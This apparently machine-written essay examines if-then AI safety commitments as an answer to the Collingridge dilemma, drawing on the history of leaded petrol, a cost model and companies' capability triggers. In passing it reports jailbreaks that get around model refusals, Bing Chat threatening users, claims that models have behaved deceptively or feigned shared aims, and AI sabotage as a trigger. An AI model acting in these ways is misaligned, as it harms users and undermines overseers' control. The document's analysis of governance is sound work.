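# If-then AI commitments as an answer to the Collingridge dilemma

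## The Collingridge dilemma and if-then commitments

The Collingridge dilemma is a problem in governing technology. People can change a new technology cheaply, but they cannot yet tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, they have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. David Collingridge, a researcher in the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston in Birmingham, described the dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

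If-then commitments are a much younger idea. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) began to adopt them in 2023. A company promises that if one of its systems turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the company will put certain safeguards in place and hold the system back until they are ready. It makes the promise early, while it can still choose its course, and takes on the full burden of the safeguards only if the ability appears. This timing makes the promise look like an answer to Collingridge's dilemma.

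### The two halves of the dilemma

Collingridge held that to avoid a technology's bad effects, people have to know that it has or will have them, and they have to be able to change the technology. He argued that these two conditions rarely hold at the same time. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 it was easy to change how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have predicted the dirty air, the lead in petrol or the changes in social life that followed. Those effects are now well known, but cars are hard to change.

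The information problem is a failure of foresight, which Collingridge considered worse than ordinary uncertainty. Someone making decisions about cars in 1908 could not even have listed the possible outcomes, whereas an insurer knows what might happen to a house and roughly how often. Collingridge called this deciding under ignorance. He thought it doomed every attempt to escape the dilemma through better forecasting, including Bayesian decision theory, in which people assign probabilities to the outcomes and pick the option with the highest expected gain.

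The other half of the dilemma is entrenchment. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes Collingridge's formulation that by the time the consequences of a technology are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. Genus and Stirling point out that competition makes this worse, because rival firms or countries try to outdo each other at the same thing and stop looking at alternatives. Collingridge called the expense of correcting a mistaken decision its control cost, and he advised favouring technologies for which that cost would be low.

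Croy objects that the dilemma is too stark, because prediction comes in degrees. Nobody in 1990 could foresee everything that would follow from the electric car, but people could foresee much more than anyone could about the petrol car in 1908. Croy thinks many technologies, if not most, fall somewhere in between. If he is right, there is room for a policy that needs only partial foresight. Someone who writes an if-then commitment has to name an ability that would be dangerous, but doesn't have to know when or whether it will appear.

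### Lead in petrol

The history of leaded petrol is less tidy than the story of the car in 1908 suggests. In the early 1920s General Motors wanted an additive to stop engine knock, which happens when petrol ignites too soon, and it chose tetraethyl lead. Needleman and Gee show in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that the warnings came almost at once. In 1922 a chemist told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang in the air of busy streets. Workers at the plants that made the additive began to hallucinate, and about a dozen died. In May 1925 the Surgeon General called industry and public health experts to a conference in Washington, where the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that the poisoning would build up too gradually for anyone to notice, and that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol by the time the government recognised the danger.

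Henderson had described the entrenchment problem fifty-five years before Collingridge's book, but he lacked proof. A committee of scientists studied 252 garage attendants, chauffeurs and factory workers over seven months and found "no good grounds" for a ban. Its members said that wider use and longer exposure might give a different result, and they urged the Public Health Service to keep investigating, but it never did. For the next forty years the Ethyl Corporation, which produced the additive, and General Motors conducted and funded all the research on it. By 1937 at least 70 percent of American petrol contained lead. The United States began phasing it out only in the 1970s, and Europe followed later.

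So the information problem depended partly on how much evidence officials wanted before they would act, and partly on who went looking for it. In *An Analysis of Some Control Strategies for Environmental Lead*, a doctoral thesis that Collingridge supervised, McEvoy (1979) found the evidence still inconclusive fifty-four years after the Washington conference. By then, car exhausts accounted for more than 90 percent of the lead in the air. Several studies suggested that low levels of exposure might harm children's mental development, but the manufacturers could reply that nobody had traced any recorded case of childhood illness to exhaust fumes.

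McEvoy could estimate the cost of removing the lead fairly accurately, counting the effects on refineries and engines together, but he could not put a value on the benefit. He therefore ranked the possible measures by their cost per unit of lead removed from people's blood. He treated the spending as an insurance premium, because the damage might be irreversible if the fears were correct and the government waited for proof. Both halves of the dilemma applied at once in 1979, because lead had become entrenched before anyone had established its effects.

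### What an if-then commitment is

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data, and a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run and modify the model. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do.

Holden Karnofsky explained if-then commitments in a primer published in September 2024 by the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank. He credits the term to an earlier paper. Under such a commitment, if an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or further development if it needs time to arrange them. Karnofsky calls the triggering capability a tripwire. A company can adopt such a rule voluntarily, or a regulator can impose it.

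Karnofsky's worked example concerns chemical and biological weapons. Few people know how to make such a weapon, and fewer still would want to. He cites an estimate from congressional testimony that about 30,000 people could assemble an influenza virus from a published genome. An expert might, however, be able to coach a beginner remotely by answering questions and looking at photographs of the work in progress. If an AI model could do the same, anyone with access to it could get this coaching. Karnofsky presents this as a hypothesis that researchers were still testing, and notes that tight controls on materials such as synthetic DNA might stop even a well-advised attacker.

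The trigger is an AI model's ability to advise a malicious novice, in conversation, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, Karnofsky says the novice probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. A substantial chance might mean more than 10 percent. He doesn't specify how much damage would count as catastrophic, but offers the Covid-19 pandemic, with its estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as one point of reference.

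Under the commitment, if a model has this ability, the developer may release it only in ways that would reliably prevent a determined person from getting such advice out of it. The developer must also store the weights so securely that a terrorist would be highly unlikely to obtain them.

Each safeguard would be of little use without the other. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users have repeatedly found patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks, that get around the refusals. Even if no user could do this, someone who stole the weights could train the refusals away. The same reasoning applies to developers who publish their weights for anyone to download, though Karnofsky treats the right rule for them as an open question, given how much good such releases can do.

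A developer that cannot provide both safeguards should not deploy the model, or even store it. Karnofsky adds that in practice this probably means pausing development once there are signs that the trigger is near. For models that lack the ability, the only extra requirement is testing. This is a large part of the appeal, since someone who expects the danger next year can agree to the same promise as someone who thinks it will never come.

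It is hard to test directly whether a model has reached the trigger. The ideal evaluation would give half of a group of novices the model and the other half only textbooks and a search engine, then see who managed to build and release the weapon. No one can run that experiment. A safer version would have volunteers carry out comparable laboratory work on a harmless substitute, but that is slow and expensive. Most testers in 2024 therefore relied on much easier tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that answers badly is unlikely to be a good adviser, but a good score is harder to interpret because answering questions is simpler than guiding a beginner through months of laboratory work.

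### From the first policy to Seoul

Karnofsky wrote as an advocate, having worked in 2023 with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to define what they called responsible scaling policies and argue for them publicly. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced the first such policy in September 2023. It defined a series of AI safety levels with increasingly strict precautions, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Anthropic also promised to pause whenever its ability to build larger models exceeded its ability to meet the precautions, but it revised this promise in 2026.

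OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. OpenAI would deploy a model only if it rated medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and would continue developing it only if it rated high or lower. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework came in 2024. As the Carnegie Endowment primer notes, Google DeepMind listed its triggers, which it called critical capability levels, but did not say which safeguards went with which level, leaving that to be decided later, case by case. This left much of the "then" unspecified and lost part of the benefit of committing in advance. Companies' published policies on which capabilities will trigger which responses are now generally called frontier safety frameworks.

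At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write similar frameworks before the next summit, in France in 2025. The signatories included Meta, Mistral and xAI, which had all released models with public weights. Each company was to set thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable, and to explain how it had chosen them. A company that could not keep the risks below its thresholds would not develop or deploy the model. The companies were to seek input from "trusted actors", including home governments as appropriate, but would set the thresholds themselves.

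Whoever writes an if-then commitment has to define its trigger early, for models that do not yet exist. Karnofsky grants that this is inherently difficult and that many of the first evaluations and safeguards could look ill-conceived after a year or two of learning. His own example depends on several numbers that he hedges with "perhaps" and "for instance", and on a level of damage that he does not specify. Another author could choose $5,000 or a 50 percent chance of success, and the same commitment would then take effect at a quite different point in AI development.

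The history of lead shows how much can depend on such a threshold. Robert Kehoe, the toxicologist who opened the scientific case for industry at the 1925 conference, later directed a laboratory that General Motors, DuPont and Ethyl had paid to establish. He concluded that lead did harm only above 80 micrograms per 100 millilitres of blood. McEvoy noted that ordinary environmental exposure would never be expected to bring anyone to that level; typical readings in British cities were 10 to 25. Needleman and Gee report later research linking lead to neurological and behavioural damage at 5 micrograms and below. Genus and Stirling use the term "Kehoe problem" for the dominance of a field and its agenda by a few experts, and they give his mistaken limit as the original case.

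If a government had promised to remove lead from petrol once the public's blood lead levels passed Kehoe's limit, it could have kept its promise without removing the lead, because levels stayed below the limit. This would have been true even if its response was ready and its intentions were honest. The example raises the question of whether fixing the response in advance keeps AI development open to change or passes the difficulty to whoever writes the trigger.

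## How a commitment made in advance is meant to escape the dilemma

Supporters of if-then commitments start from a timing problem much like Collingridge's. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, a follow-up to his primer, Karnofsky (2024) describes it as a dilemma for policymakers. They understand the main risks of AI poorly, so rules made now could be badly designed and obstruct progress, but moving too slowly could mean tolerating a high level of risk. Research would help, though Karnofsky thinks it could easily take decades to mature. The difficulty is partly that the worrying systems do not exist yet, so researchers have no such models to study and no incidents to count. By the time they do, the risk may already be serious.

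### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review that grew out of a summit of governments at Bletchley Park in 2023, calls the same difficulty the evidence dilemma. If governments act early on limited evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared, and a sudden leap in capabilities could make it impossible to reduce the risk. According to the report, frameworks that trigger specific safeguards when new evidence of risk appears "may reduce this dilemma". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes this idea at length.

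In the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add that acting too early can entrench ineffective interventions. They list if-then commitments among the methods of reducing AI risk but find that evidence of such methods working in practice is limited, partly because incident reporting is sparse.

The evidence dilemma differs from Collingridge's dilemma in what goes wrong when action comes late. Collingridge feared that a technology would become too hard to change. Bengio and colleagues fear mainly that harm will arrive before anyone is ready for it, which could happen even with a technology that few people depend on. They also find that rules can become entrenched, which can make early regulation hard to correct. Karnofsky similarly argues that a company can revise a voluntary commitment as often as it likes, but every change to a law means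 a new political battle, and removing powers that legislators have given an agency may take another.

The link from Collingridge to if-then commitments is an interpretation. Karnofsky states the dilemma without mentioning him, and writers on AI who do mention him have offered other remedies. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) quotes Collingridge and proposes the European Union's AI Act as the answer, including its regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test a system under official supervision before putting it on the market. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) uses Collingridge to frame the question of when governments should act. Its example of acting too early is a 2001 moratorium, after which the United States fell behind in stem-cell research. Its example of acting too late is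 social media, which governments left alone for two decades and whose harms they are now struggling with.

Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, comes closest to connecting if-then commitments with the Collingridge dilemma. He proposes predefined if-then triggers for ministries, courts and other public bodies in response to the evidence dilemma. If certain capabilities or patterns of incidents emerge, stricter access controls, independent review or suspension would follow automatically. But he does not mention Collingridge either, and he acknowledges that he has not tested his framework.

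A commitment made in advance can answer the Collingridge dilemma only if people who disagree about the danger can agree on the response, and do so before too much depends on the technology. The commitment must also impose most of its burdens only if the danger comes closer.

### Agreeing on a response without agreeing on the danger

In 2024 California's legislators, companies and academics were arguing over SB 1047, a bill that would have made AI developers write safety commitments and keep to them. That September, seventeen researchers responded to the dispute with *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They observed that people disagreed about which risks should come first, whether and when those risks would materialise, and who should deal with them.

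Bommasani and colleagues proposed a blueprint that would match conditions that might arise in society to candidate policy responses. A condition could be a specific model capability or a specific demonstrated harm. They thought that people who disagreed about how much AI would raise the likelihood of large cyberattacks could still make progress on what to do if it did. They wanted a series of meetings to prepare for the blueprint with a taxonomy of risks, research on how much AI adds to each risk, and a taxonomy of possible interventions.

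An article in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noted the resemblance to if-then commitments and called the approach "worldview-agnostic", because people can accept it whatever they expect of AI. But Karnofsky's proposal is a promise that somebody makes and is supposed to keep, whereas Bommasani and colleagues propose a shared plan that binds nobody until a government adopts it.

The list of signatories is some evidence that such agreement is possible. Arvind Narayanan signed. He and Sayash Kapoor say in a book, quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), that estimating the probability of risk from artificial general intelligence is not meaningful. Dawn Song, who had co-written a paper with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton on managing extreme risks from AI, also signed.

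But they agreed only to look for a plan. They specified none of the conditions or responses, and their different forecasts are likely to divide them again when they try. They could even sign the same document while expecting different things from it. Someone who expects a catastrophe within two years has reason to set a low trigger and a severe response, while someone who thinks the danger is imaginary can accept a severe response only if the trigger is so high that no model will ever reach it.

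### Deciding before much depends on the technology

A developer that commits early decides how it will respond before it has much to lose by carrying out that response. The answer to the entrenchment problem depends heavily on this premise, which comes more from reading Collingridge than from the proponents of if-then commitments, who give other reasons for starting early.

In his Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky stresses preparation. A company that expects a dangerous capability in a certain number of years can work out what safeguards it will need by then and hire accordingly. Anthropic reported that it had to expand its security and safety teams greatly to have a reasonable chance of being ready. Karnofsky also hopes that if companies cannot release powerful models without strong safeguards, they will compete to develop those safeguards. The argument in Transformer is that if politicians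 start work only when a model reaches the trigger, and a law takes another 24 months, the law may come too late.

The history of leaded petrol suggests that interests matter as well. A promise in 1925 to withdraw the additive if it proved harmful would have bound a young business, whereas by 1937 the same promise would have applied to most American petrol. But General Motors was already powerful in 1925, and AI developers were not weak in 2024. Members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 complained of its emphasis on hypothetical risks and warned of unintended consequences for American competitiveness, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. At most, the premise can mean that a developer has less interest in continuing before it has a valuable model than afterwards.

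Karnofsky's later article makes the premise harder to rely on. He compares if-then commitments to a minimum viable product, a software term for a first version that is just good enough to release and learn from. He argues that companies should publish rough commitments, test them and keep revising them, and that critics should worry less about rigour and more about how often a company revises its framework and whether it resolves the questions it has left open. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and, through her, has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI.

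Karnofsky's advice suits the information problem, since people who know little should expect to change their minds, but it does nothing to solve the entrenchment problem. A company that may rewrite its promise at any time may do so when the capability is close and keeping the promise has become expensive. Some commitments openly allow this through escape clauses. An early decision helps against entrenchment only if something makes it hard to reverse later, and Karnofsky does not want early regulation to be hard to reverse.

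### Paying only if the capability appears

In *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices*, METR, then called ARC Evals, wanted these policies to reliably prevent dangerous situations without being unduly burdensome or stopping safe development. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes capability thresholds as conditions under which a risky activity may go ahead. According to the article in Transformer, a company whose models are below the threshold only has to draw up a plan and test them regularly.

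That understates the early cost, as Anthropic's hiring shows. If a company starts to build its safeguards only when the test comes back positive, they won't be ready when it needs them. Google DeepMind's researchers accept a similar condition in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They reject waiting for conclusive evidence of severe harms, but they put off work on some risks until they have more evidence about the relevant capabilities. They expect to foresee those risks in time as long as research on safety and security speeds up in parallel. That research costs money even if the danger never arrives.

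The effect of an inconclusive test depends on who has the burden of proof. The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes frameworks that impose safeguards when evidence of danger appears from frameworks that require a developer to show that a model is safe before release. If a test is inconclusive, the developer may proceed under the first kind but must stop under the second. Most if-then commitments begin as the first kind, but a developer can move towards the second by applying its safeguards whenever it cannot rule out a dangerous capability. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did this in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons. Such a policy misses fewer dangers but produces more false alarms.

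### Comparing the expected costs

A simple calculation shows how much the argument depends on a commitment working. Suppose a dangerous capability will appear with probability p. One policy is to act early by imposing full safeguards now, at a cost of E. This prevents the harm if the capability appears, but it costs E even if the capability never does.

Another option is to wait. If the danger comes, with probability p, society suffers harm D and then a further loss W in bringing an entrenched technology under control, so the expected loss from waiting is p(D + W).

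The conditional policy costs m in upkeep, which covers testing and preparation. If the capability appears, the commitment works with probability q, and the response at the trigger costs T. With probability 1 − q it fails, and society pays D + W just as if it had waited. If the capability does not appear, a false alarm may still set off the response, with probability f. The expected cost is therefore:

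p[qT + (1 − q)(D + W)] + (1 − p)fT + m

These values are invented, and only their relative sizes matter: p = 0.2, E = 30, D = 200, W = 50, T = 40, f = 0.1 and m = 2. Acting early then costs 30, and waiting costs 0.2 × (200 + 50) = 50.

Suppose the commitment is 90 percent reliable. If the danger comes, the average cost is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 250 = 61. The danger has a one-in-five chance of coming, so it adds 0.2 × 61 = 12.2 to the expected cost. False alarms add 0.8 × 0.1 × 40 = 3.2 and upkeep adds 2, for a total of 17.4, which is much lower than the expected cost of either alternative.

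Each drop of 0.1 in reliability (q) adds 4.2 to the cost of the conditional policy. At q = 0.6 the policy costs 30, the same as acting early, and below that it is worse. It still costs less than waiting as long as q is above about 0.12. An unreliable commitment can therefore be much better than doing nothing and still be the wrong choice if early action is available. Karnofsky believes that the realistic alternative to preliminary commitments is to hold off on managing the risks until they are much clearer. If he is right, the relevant threshold is 0.12, not 0.6. His opponents would have to show that a government could have acted early.

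The table below changes one value at a time and compares the conditional policy with the cheaper of the other two. All the figures are calculated from the invented values.

| Change from the starting values | Cheaper alternative | Conditional policy at q = 0.9 | Reliability needed to match the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Acting early, 30 | 17.4 | 0.60 |
| Response cost T rises from 40 to 100 | Acting early, 30 | 33.0 | 1.00 |
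| Harm D rises from 200 to 400 | Acting early, 30 | 21.4 | 0.80 |
| False-alarm rate f rises from 0.1 to 0.5 | Acting early, 30 | 30.2 | 0.90 |
| Chance of danger p rises from 0.2 to 0.5 | Acting early, 30 | 34.5 | 0.94 |
| Chance of danger p falls from 0.2 to 0.05 | Waiting, 12.5 | 8.9 | 0.55 |

The cost of the response, T, deserves the most attention because entrenchment can still raise it. Under the conditional policy, T looks low as long as the response comes while the technology is still easy to change. If customers and investors already depend on the next model when it reaches the trigger, holding it back will cost much more. If T rises from 40 to 100, the commitment has to work every time just to match early action.

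Larger harms also require more reliability. In the table, doubling D raises the required reliability from 0.60 to 0.80. *The Alignment Trap* (2025), which offers a formal version of Collingridge's dilemma for AI, assumes that the potential damage grows with a system's capability while society's tolerance for catastrophe shrinks. Under that assumption, a commitment reliable enough for one generation of models may not be for the next.

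High reliability is difficult to achieve because four things have to go right in succession: someone must have chosen the right trigger, the tests must detect it in time, the response must be ready, and the developer must keep its promise. If these are independent and each has a 90 percent chance, the commitment's overall reliability is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and it costs 27.6, slightly less than acting early. If each has an 85 percent chance, the reliability falls to 0.52 and the cost rises to 33.3. The conditional policy becomes worse than early action when the chance for each step falls below about 88 percent, so quite small weaknesses can reverse the result.

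Assuming that the links fail independently may be too pessimistic. The same commercial pressure could make a company hurry its tests, neglect its safeguards and break its promise. Failures with a common cause tend to happen together, so there are more occasions when nothing fails. If each of four links is 90 percent reliable, overall reliability could be as high as 90 percent, which would require the failures to coincide completely.

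The calculation also treats every failure as total, but Karnofsky argues that many different threats call for the same safeguards, and that strong security for model weights would probably help against dangers that nobody has thought of yet. A developer that had chosen the wrong trigger might therefore still have some useful protection when another danger came. The formula also favors early action because it assumes that early safeguards always work. If they failed one time in five, acting early would cost 40, and a commitment would need a reliability of only 0.36 to match it.

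The same arithmetic shows that people can agree on the conditional policy without sharing a forecast only if their forecasts fall within a certain range. With q at 0.9 and the other starting values unchanged, the policy has the lowest expected loss for anyone who puts the chance of danger between about 3 and 42 percent. With q at 0.66, the upper limit falls to 22 percent. People who put the chance above the upper limit do better to insist on early action, and their reason need not be impatience or ideology. Fewer people therefore have good reason to accept a commitment as a compromise when it is less reliable.

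Collingridge would have objected to this exercise, since he thought probabilities and expected costs were no use to people deciding under ignorance. His objection is fair against anyone who takes 17.4 as a forecast, because nobody knows p, and p is the number the parties dispute. But the break-even values don't require such a forecast. Someone who already has a view of p, D and T can use them to work out how reliable a commitment would have to be to be worth choosing.

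### Whether asking for evidence favours delay

In the blueprint proposal, Bommasani and colleagues wanted the evidence of a risk to meet a high standard before policymakers adopted any "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues think such demands can become a way of doing nothing. They compare recent statements about AI with older ones about tobacco and the climate. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence. In 1990 Fred Singer argued that the science of climate change was too uncertain to justify drastic steps.

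Their deeper complaint is that the available evidence is biased. Companies decide what to disclose. Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened users after its release in February 2023, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also hard to measure, and others have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times without disaster before it exploded in 1986, and those successes helped engineers discount the warnings.

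Casper and colleagues also criticise the blueprint. They find its milestones too vague to tell when they have been reached, and they fear that politicians could use similar arguments to delay action. They also report that five of the seventeen signatories had undisclosed affiliations with companies, including Meta. Such ties do not prove an argument wrong, but the history of leaded petrol shows why readers would want to know about them.

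Defenders of if-then commitments can reply that their trigger is a capability, not a harm. The argument in Transformer starts from the fact that nobody wants to see real-world evidence of an AI catastrophe. A test can show that a model is able to guide a novice through making a weapon before any novice has tried. In 1979, the lead manufacturers' critics could not trace a child's illness to its source, and a capability trigger would not require that kind of proof. The reply does not cover the whole blueprint, because Bommasani and colleagues also allowed demonstrated harms as conditions, and a government that relied on those would have to wait for people to get hurt.

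Even a capability trigger allows delay, because someone has to establish that a model has the capability. A company that would lose money by reaching the trigger can call a result ambiguous and ask for more tests. This is why Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and they accept that weak evidence can sometimes justify postponing it. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by making them register their models, report incidents or commission outside risk assessments. Weak evidence is a reason to introduce these process rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence and cost comparatively little.

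Casper and colleagues list fifteen such measures. By their count, the United Kingdom and the United States each had only one in place in February 2025, a government institute for AI. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), a follow-up to the blueprint proposal, moved some way towards this position. It said that policy should help to generate evidence as well as follow it, and that disagreement among experts could prompt policymakers to speed up the search for evidence. It listed AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control among the risks on which experts disagree most.

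An if-then commitment combines both kinds of rule. The duty to test begins at once, and the restriction on the model comes later, if at all. The upkeep m in the calculation above pays for the evidence on which everything else depends, so a developer that cuts testing to save money lowers m slightly but may lower q a great deal. The objection is therefore strongest against commitments that leave the amount and quality of testing to the company that would bear the cost of a positive result.

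*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, takes the complaint about delay further. It lists what people in 2020 might have written down as grounds for pausing AI development, such as a model that behaves deceptively or pretends to share its developers' aims. The post argues that models have since done all or nearly all of these things, and that companies should pause as if they had promised to. The list was written with hindsight, so it cannot prove what anyone would have promised. If it is roughly right, people have stopped being alarmed by certain abilities as they got used to them, which is a reason to put triggers in writing early. But people in 2020 might also have chosen bad triggers, and pausing at those points might have sacrificed a great deal and prevented very little harm.

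## Choosing capabilities that stand in for harms

An if-then commitment is triggered by a capability, so that people can act before harm occurs. Writing one requires describing a threat, identifying a capability that would make it possible and that testers can look for in a model, and deciding what level of that capability would be too dangerous without extra safeguards.

By late 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published triggers, but none had explained how it chose them. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) set out a method and six candidates. He warned that further analysis might undermine any of them or reveal better ones.

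### From a threat to a trigger

In the biological weapon example, the threat is an attack by a novice, the capability is giving expert advice, and the level is advice good enough to give the novice a substantial chance of success. Each step depends on a factual assumption that could be wrong, such as that most would-be attackers lack expertise rather than materials.

In most of his cases, Karnofsky asks what could go wrong if a model matched a certain kind of human expert and many people could run copies of it. He also assumes that the model works through a computer, as a remote employee would, so he considers software attacks but not spying in person. These assumptions exclude pure speculation, but they also exclude abilities that no human has, apart from a few that he can express in numbers.

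He then applies five criteria to each possible trigger. The threat must be plausible, meaning that a model with the capability would add to the risks society already faces if it were widely released without special safeguards. The safeguards must be hard to provide, because a developer could adopt cheap, quick ones immediately instead of making a conditional promise. The possible damage must be very high, with either a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. The description of the capability must be exact enough to guide the design of a "limit eval", Karnofsky's name for the hardest evaluation that testers could in principle run within a year or so. Finally, the capability must be one that might emerge fairly soon.

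The damage criterion rules out many capabilities, because Karnofsky counts only the damage that would remain after society had reacted to early incidents. A model could be very useful to fraudsters, but fraud fails the criterion because banks would notice the first losses and spend more on detection, perhaps using the same kind of AI, before the total grew too large.

In principle, Karnofsky wants the expected damage that the safeguards prevent to outweigh their downsides, including delays to useful applications. He concedes that nobody can calculate this with much rigour for technology that doesn't exist yet. When he wrote, nobody had published an in-depth analysis of any of the threats on his list, and he had worked from interviews and rough estimates.

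### Six candidate triggers

| What the model can do | Harm that the trigger stands for | Hardest practical test |
|---|---|---|
| Coach a non-expert through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | Many more people could make such weapons | Amateurs attempt an equally difficult but harmless laboratory task with the model's help |
| Raise several moderately resourced state weapons programmes to the level of a top expert team in 2023 | More states could secretly develop weapons of mass destruction | Specialists of middling skill attempt safe tasks that normally need the best experts |
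| Raise a moderately resourced state's remote cyber operations to the level of the top intelligence services | Attacks on power and water plants, and theft of secrets or model weights | Typical state operators try to break into organisations that have agreed to take part |
| Dramatically speed up the discovery of valuable new software flaws | Attackers could find flaws faster than defenders repair them | Security researchers use the model and see how much faster they find flaws |
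| Make professional persuasion far more effective for the money | Manipulated elections, and easier conversion of wealth into political power | Persuasion experts try to beat the usual cost per changed vote in a randomised trial |
| Do the work of a leading company's AI researchers at similar cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress | Many dangers could develop before anyone had prepared for them | The model attempts research tasks, and the developer looks for faster progress overall |

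Karnofsky thinks the argument for the two cyber triggers is probably weaker than for some of the others. His main example for cyberattacks is NotPetya, malicious software that did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 2017, and in many years no attack does nearly that much. For biological weapons he can point to Covid-19, which cost trillions of dollars in lost output.

Persuasion raises a different difficulty, because it isn't clear what the response should be. If developers forbid political uses, the advantage may go to people who are willing to break the rules or steal a model. Karnofsky suggests that letting everyone use the capability might sometimes be the best response. Reaching this trigger would therefore lead to a closer review, which might not end in restrictions.

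The trigger for AI research stands in for the widest range of harms. Karnofsky estimates that a leading company has at most a few hundred people working on its most advanced models. If a model could replace them, the company could run so many copies that the effect might be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands of people. He expects this could bring rapid advances in weapons, cyber operations and persuasion, and dangers that are hard to predict.

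### What the companies have chosen

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, contains four triggers. One is a model that can significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. Another is a model that could replace scarce experts in developing a novel weapon. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhD graduates that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A trigger it added in March 2025 referred instead to state weapons programmes.

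Anthropic's trigger for misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, depends on how a system is used as well as what it can do. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. A company could reach this trigger by giving an existing model more access, without training a new one.

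The remaining trigger is automated research and development. Anthropic would reach it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if AI progress doubled in speed and automation plausibly accounted for much of the increase. Because progress multiplies, doubling its speed squares the annual gain. In Anthropic's illustration, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. A year at double speed would bring two normal years of progress, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

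Anthropic has reworded this trigger several times. In April 2026 it clarified that it meant the rate of progress, not researchers' productivity. In July it addressed the case where AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. Suppose progress without AI would have fallen to threefold a year, and AI tools keep it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate, since a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains, but Anthropic would not count the trigger as reached because progress is no faster than before. It says the threshold should capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and concedes that this has been difficult to define.

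Anthropic has no trigger for cyberattacks or persuasion. OpenAI has one for cyberattacks, and in September 2026 its *Path to Astra* announced that a model called Astra had met it at the Critical level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a Critical threshold, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. An equally capable Anthropic model would not reach any of the company's triggers through its cyber abilities alone.

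Even when companies consider the same threat, they can measure it against different baselines. Karnofsky quotes Google DeepMind's 2024 trigger for biological weapons, which was a model that significantly enables a non-expert to develop known threats, "compared to other means". If those means include rival AI models, the trigger becomes harder to reach each time a rival releases a stronger one. Anthropic avoids this for novel weapons by comparing its model with a world where the best available models are those of 2023.

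Karnofsky also objected to vague wording, such as OpenAI's "meaningfully improved assistance", which leaves testers to decide how much help is too much. Anthropic's weapons trigger still depends on the words "significantly help", and Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### Compute, capability, risk and harm

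A trigger can be something other than a capability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, compares capabilities with training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) and with estimates of the risk itself. A government could also wait for observed harm, as governments in effect did with leaded petrol.

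| Trigger | How early it can set off a response | How well it tracks harm |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training begins, since developers can forecast it | Poorly |
| Capability | Once testers have a model to examine, or sooner if forecasts count | Better, though it leaves out who has access and what defences exist |
| Estimated risk | As soon as someone can make a credible estimate | Directly in theory, unreliably in practice |
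| Observed harm | Only after people have suffered | Well, if someone can trace the harm to the technology |

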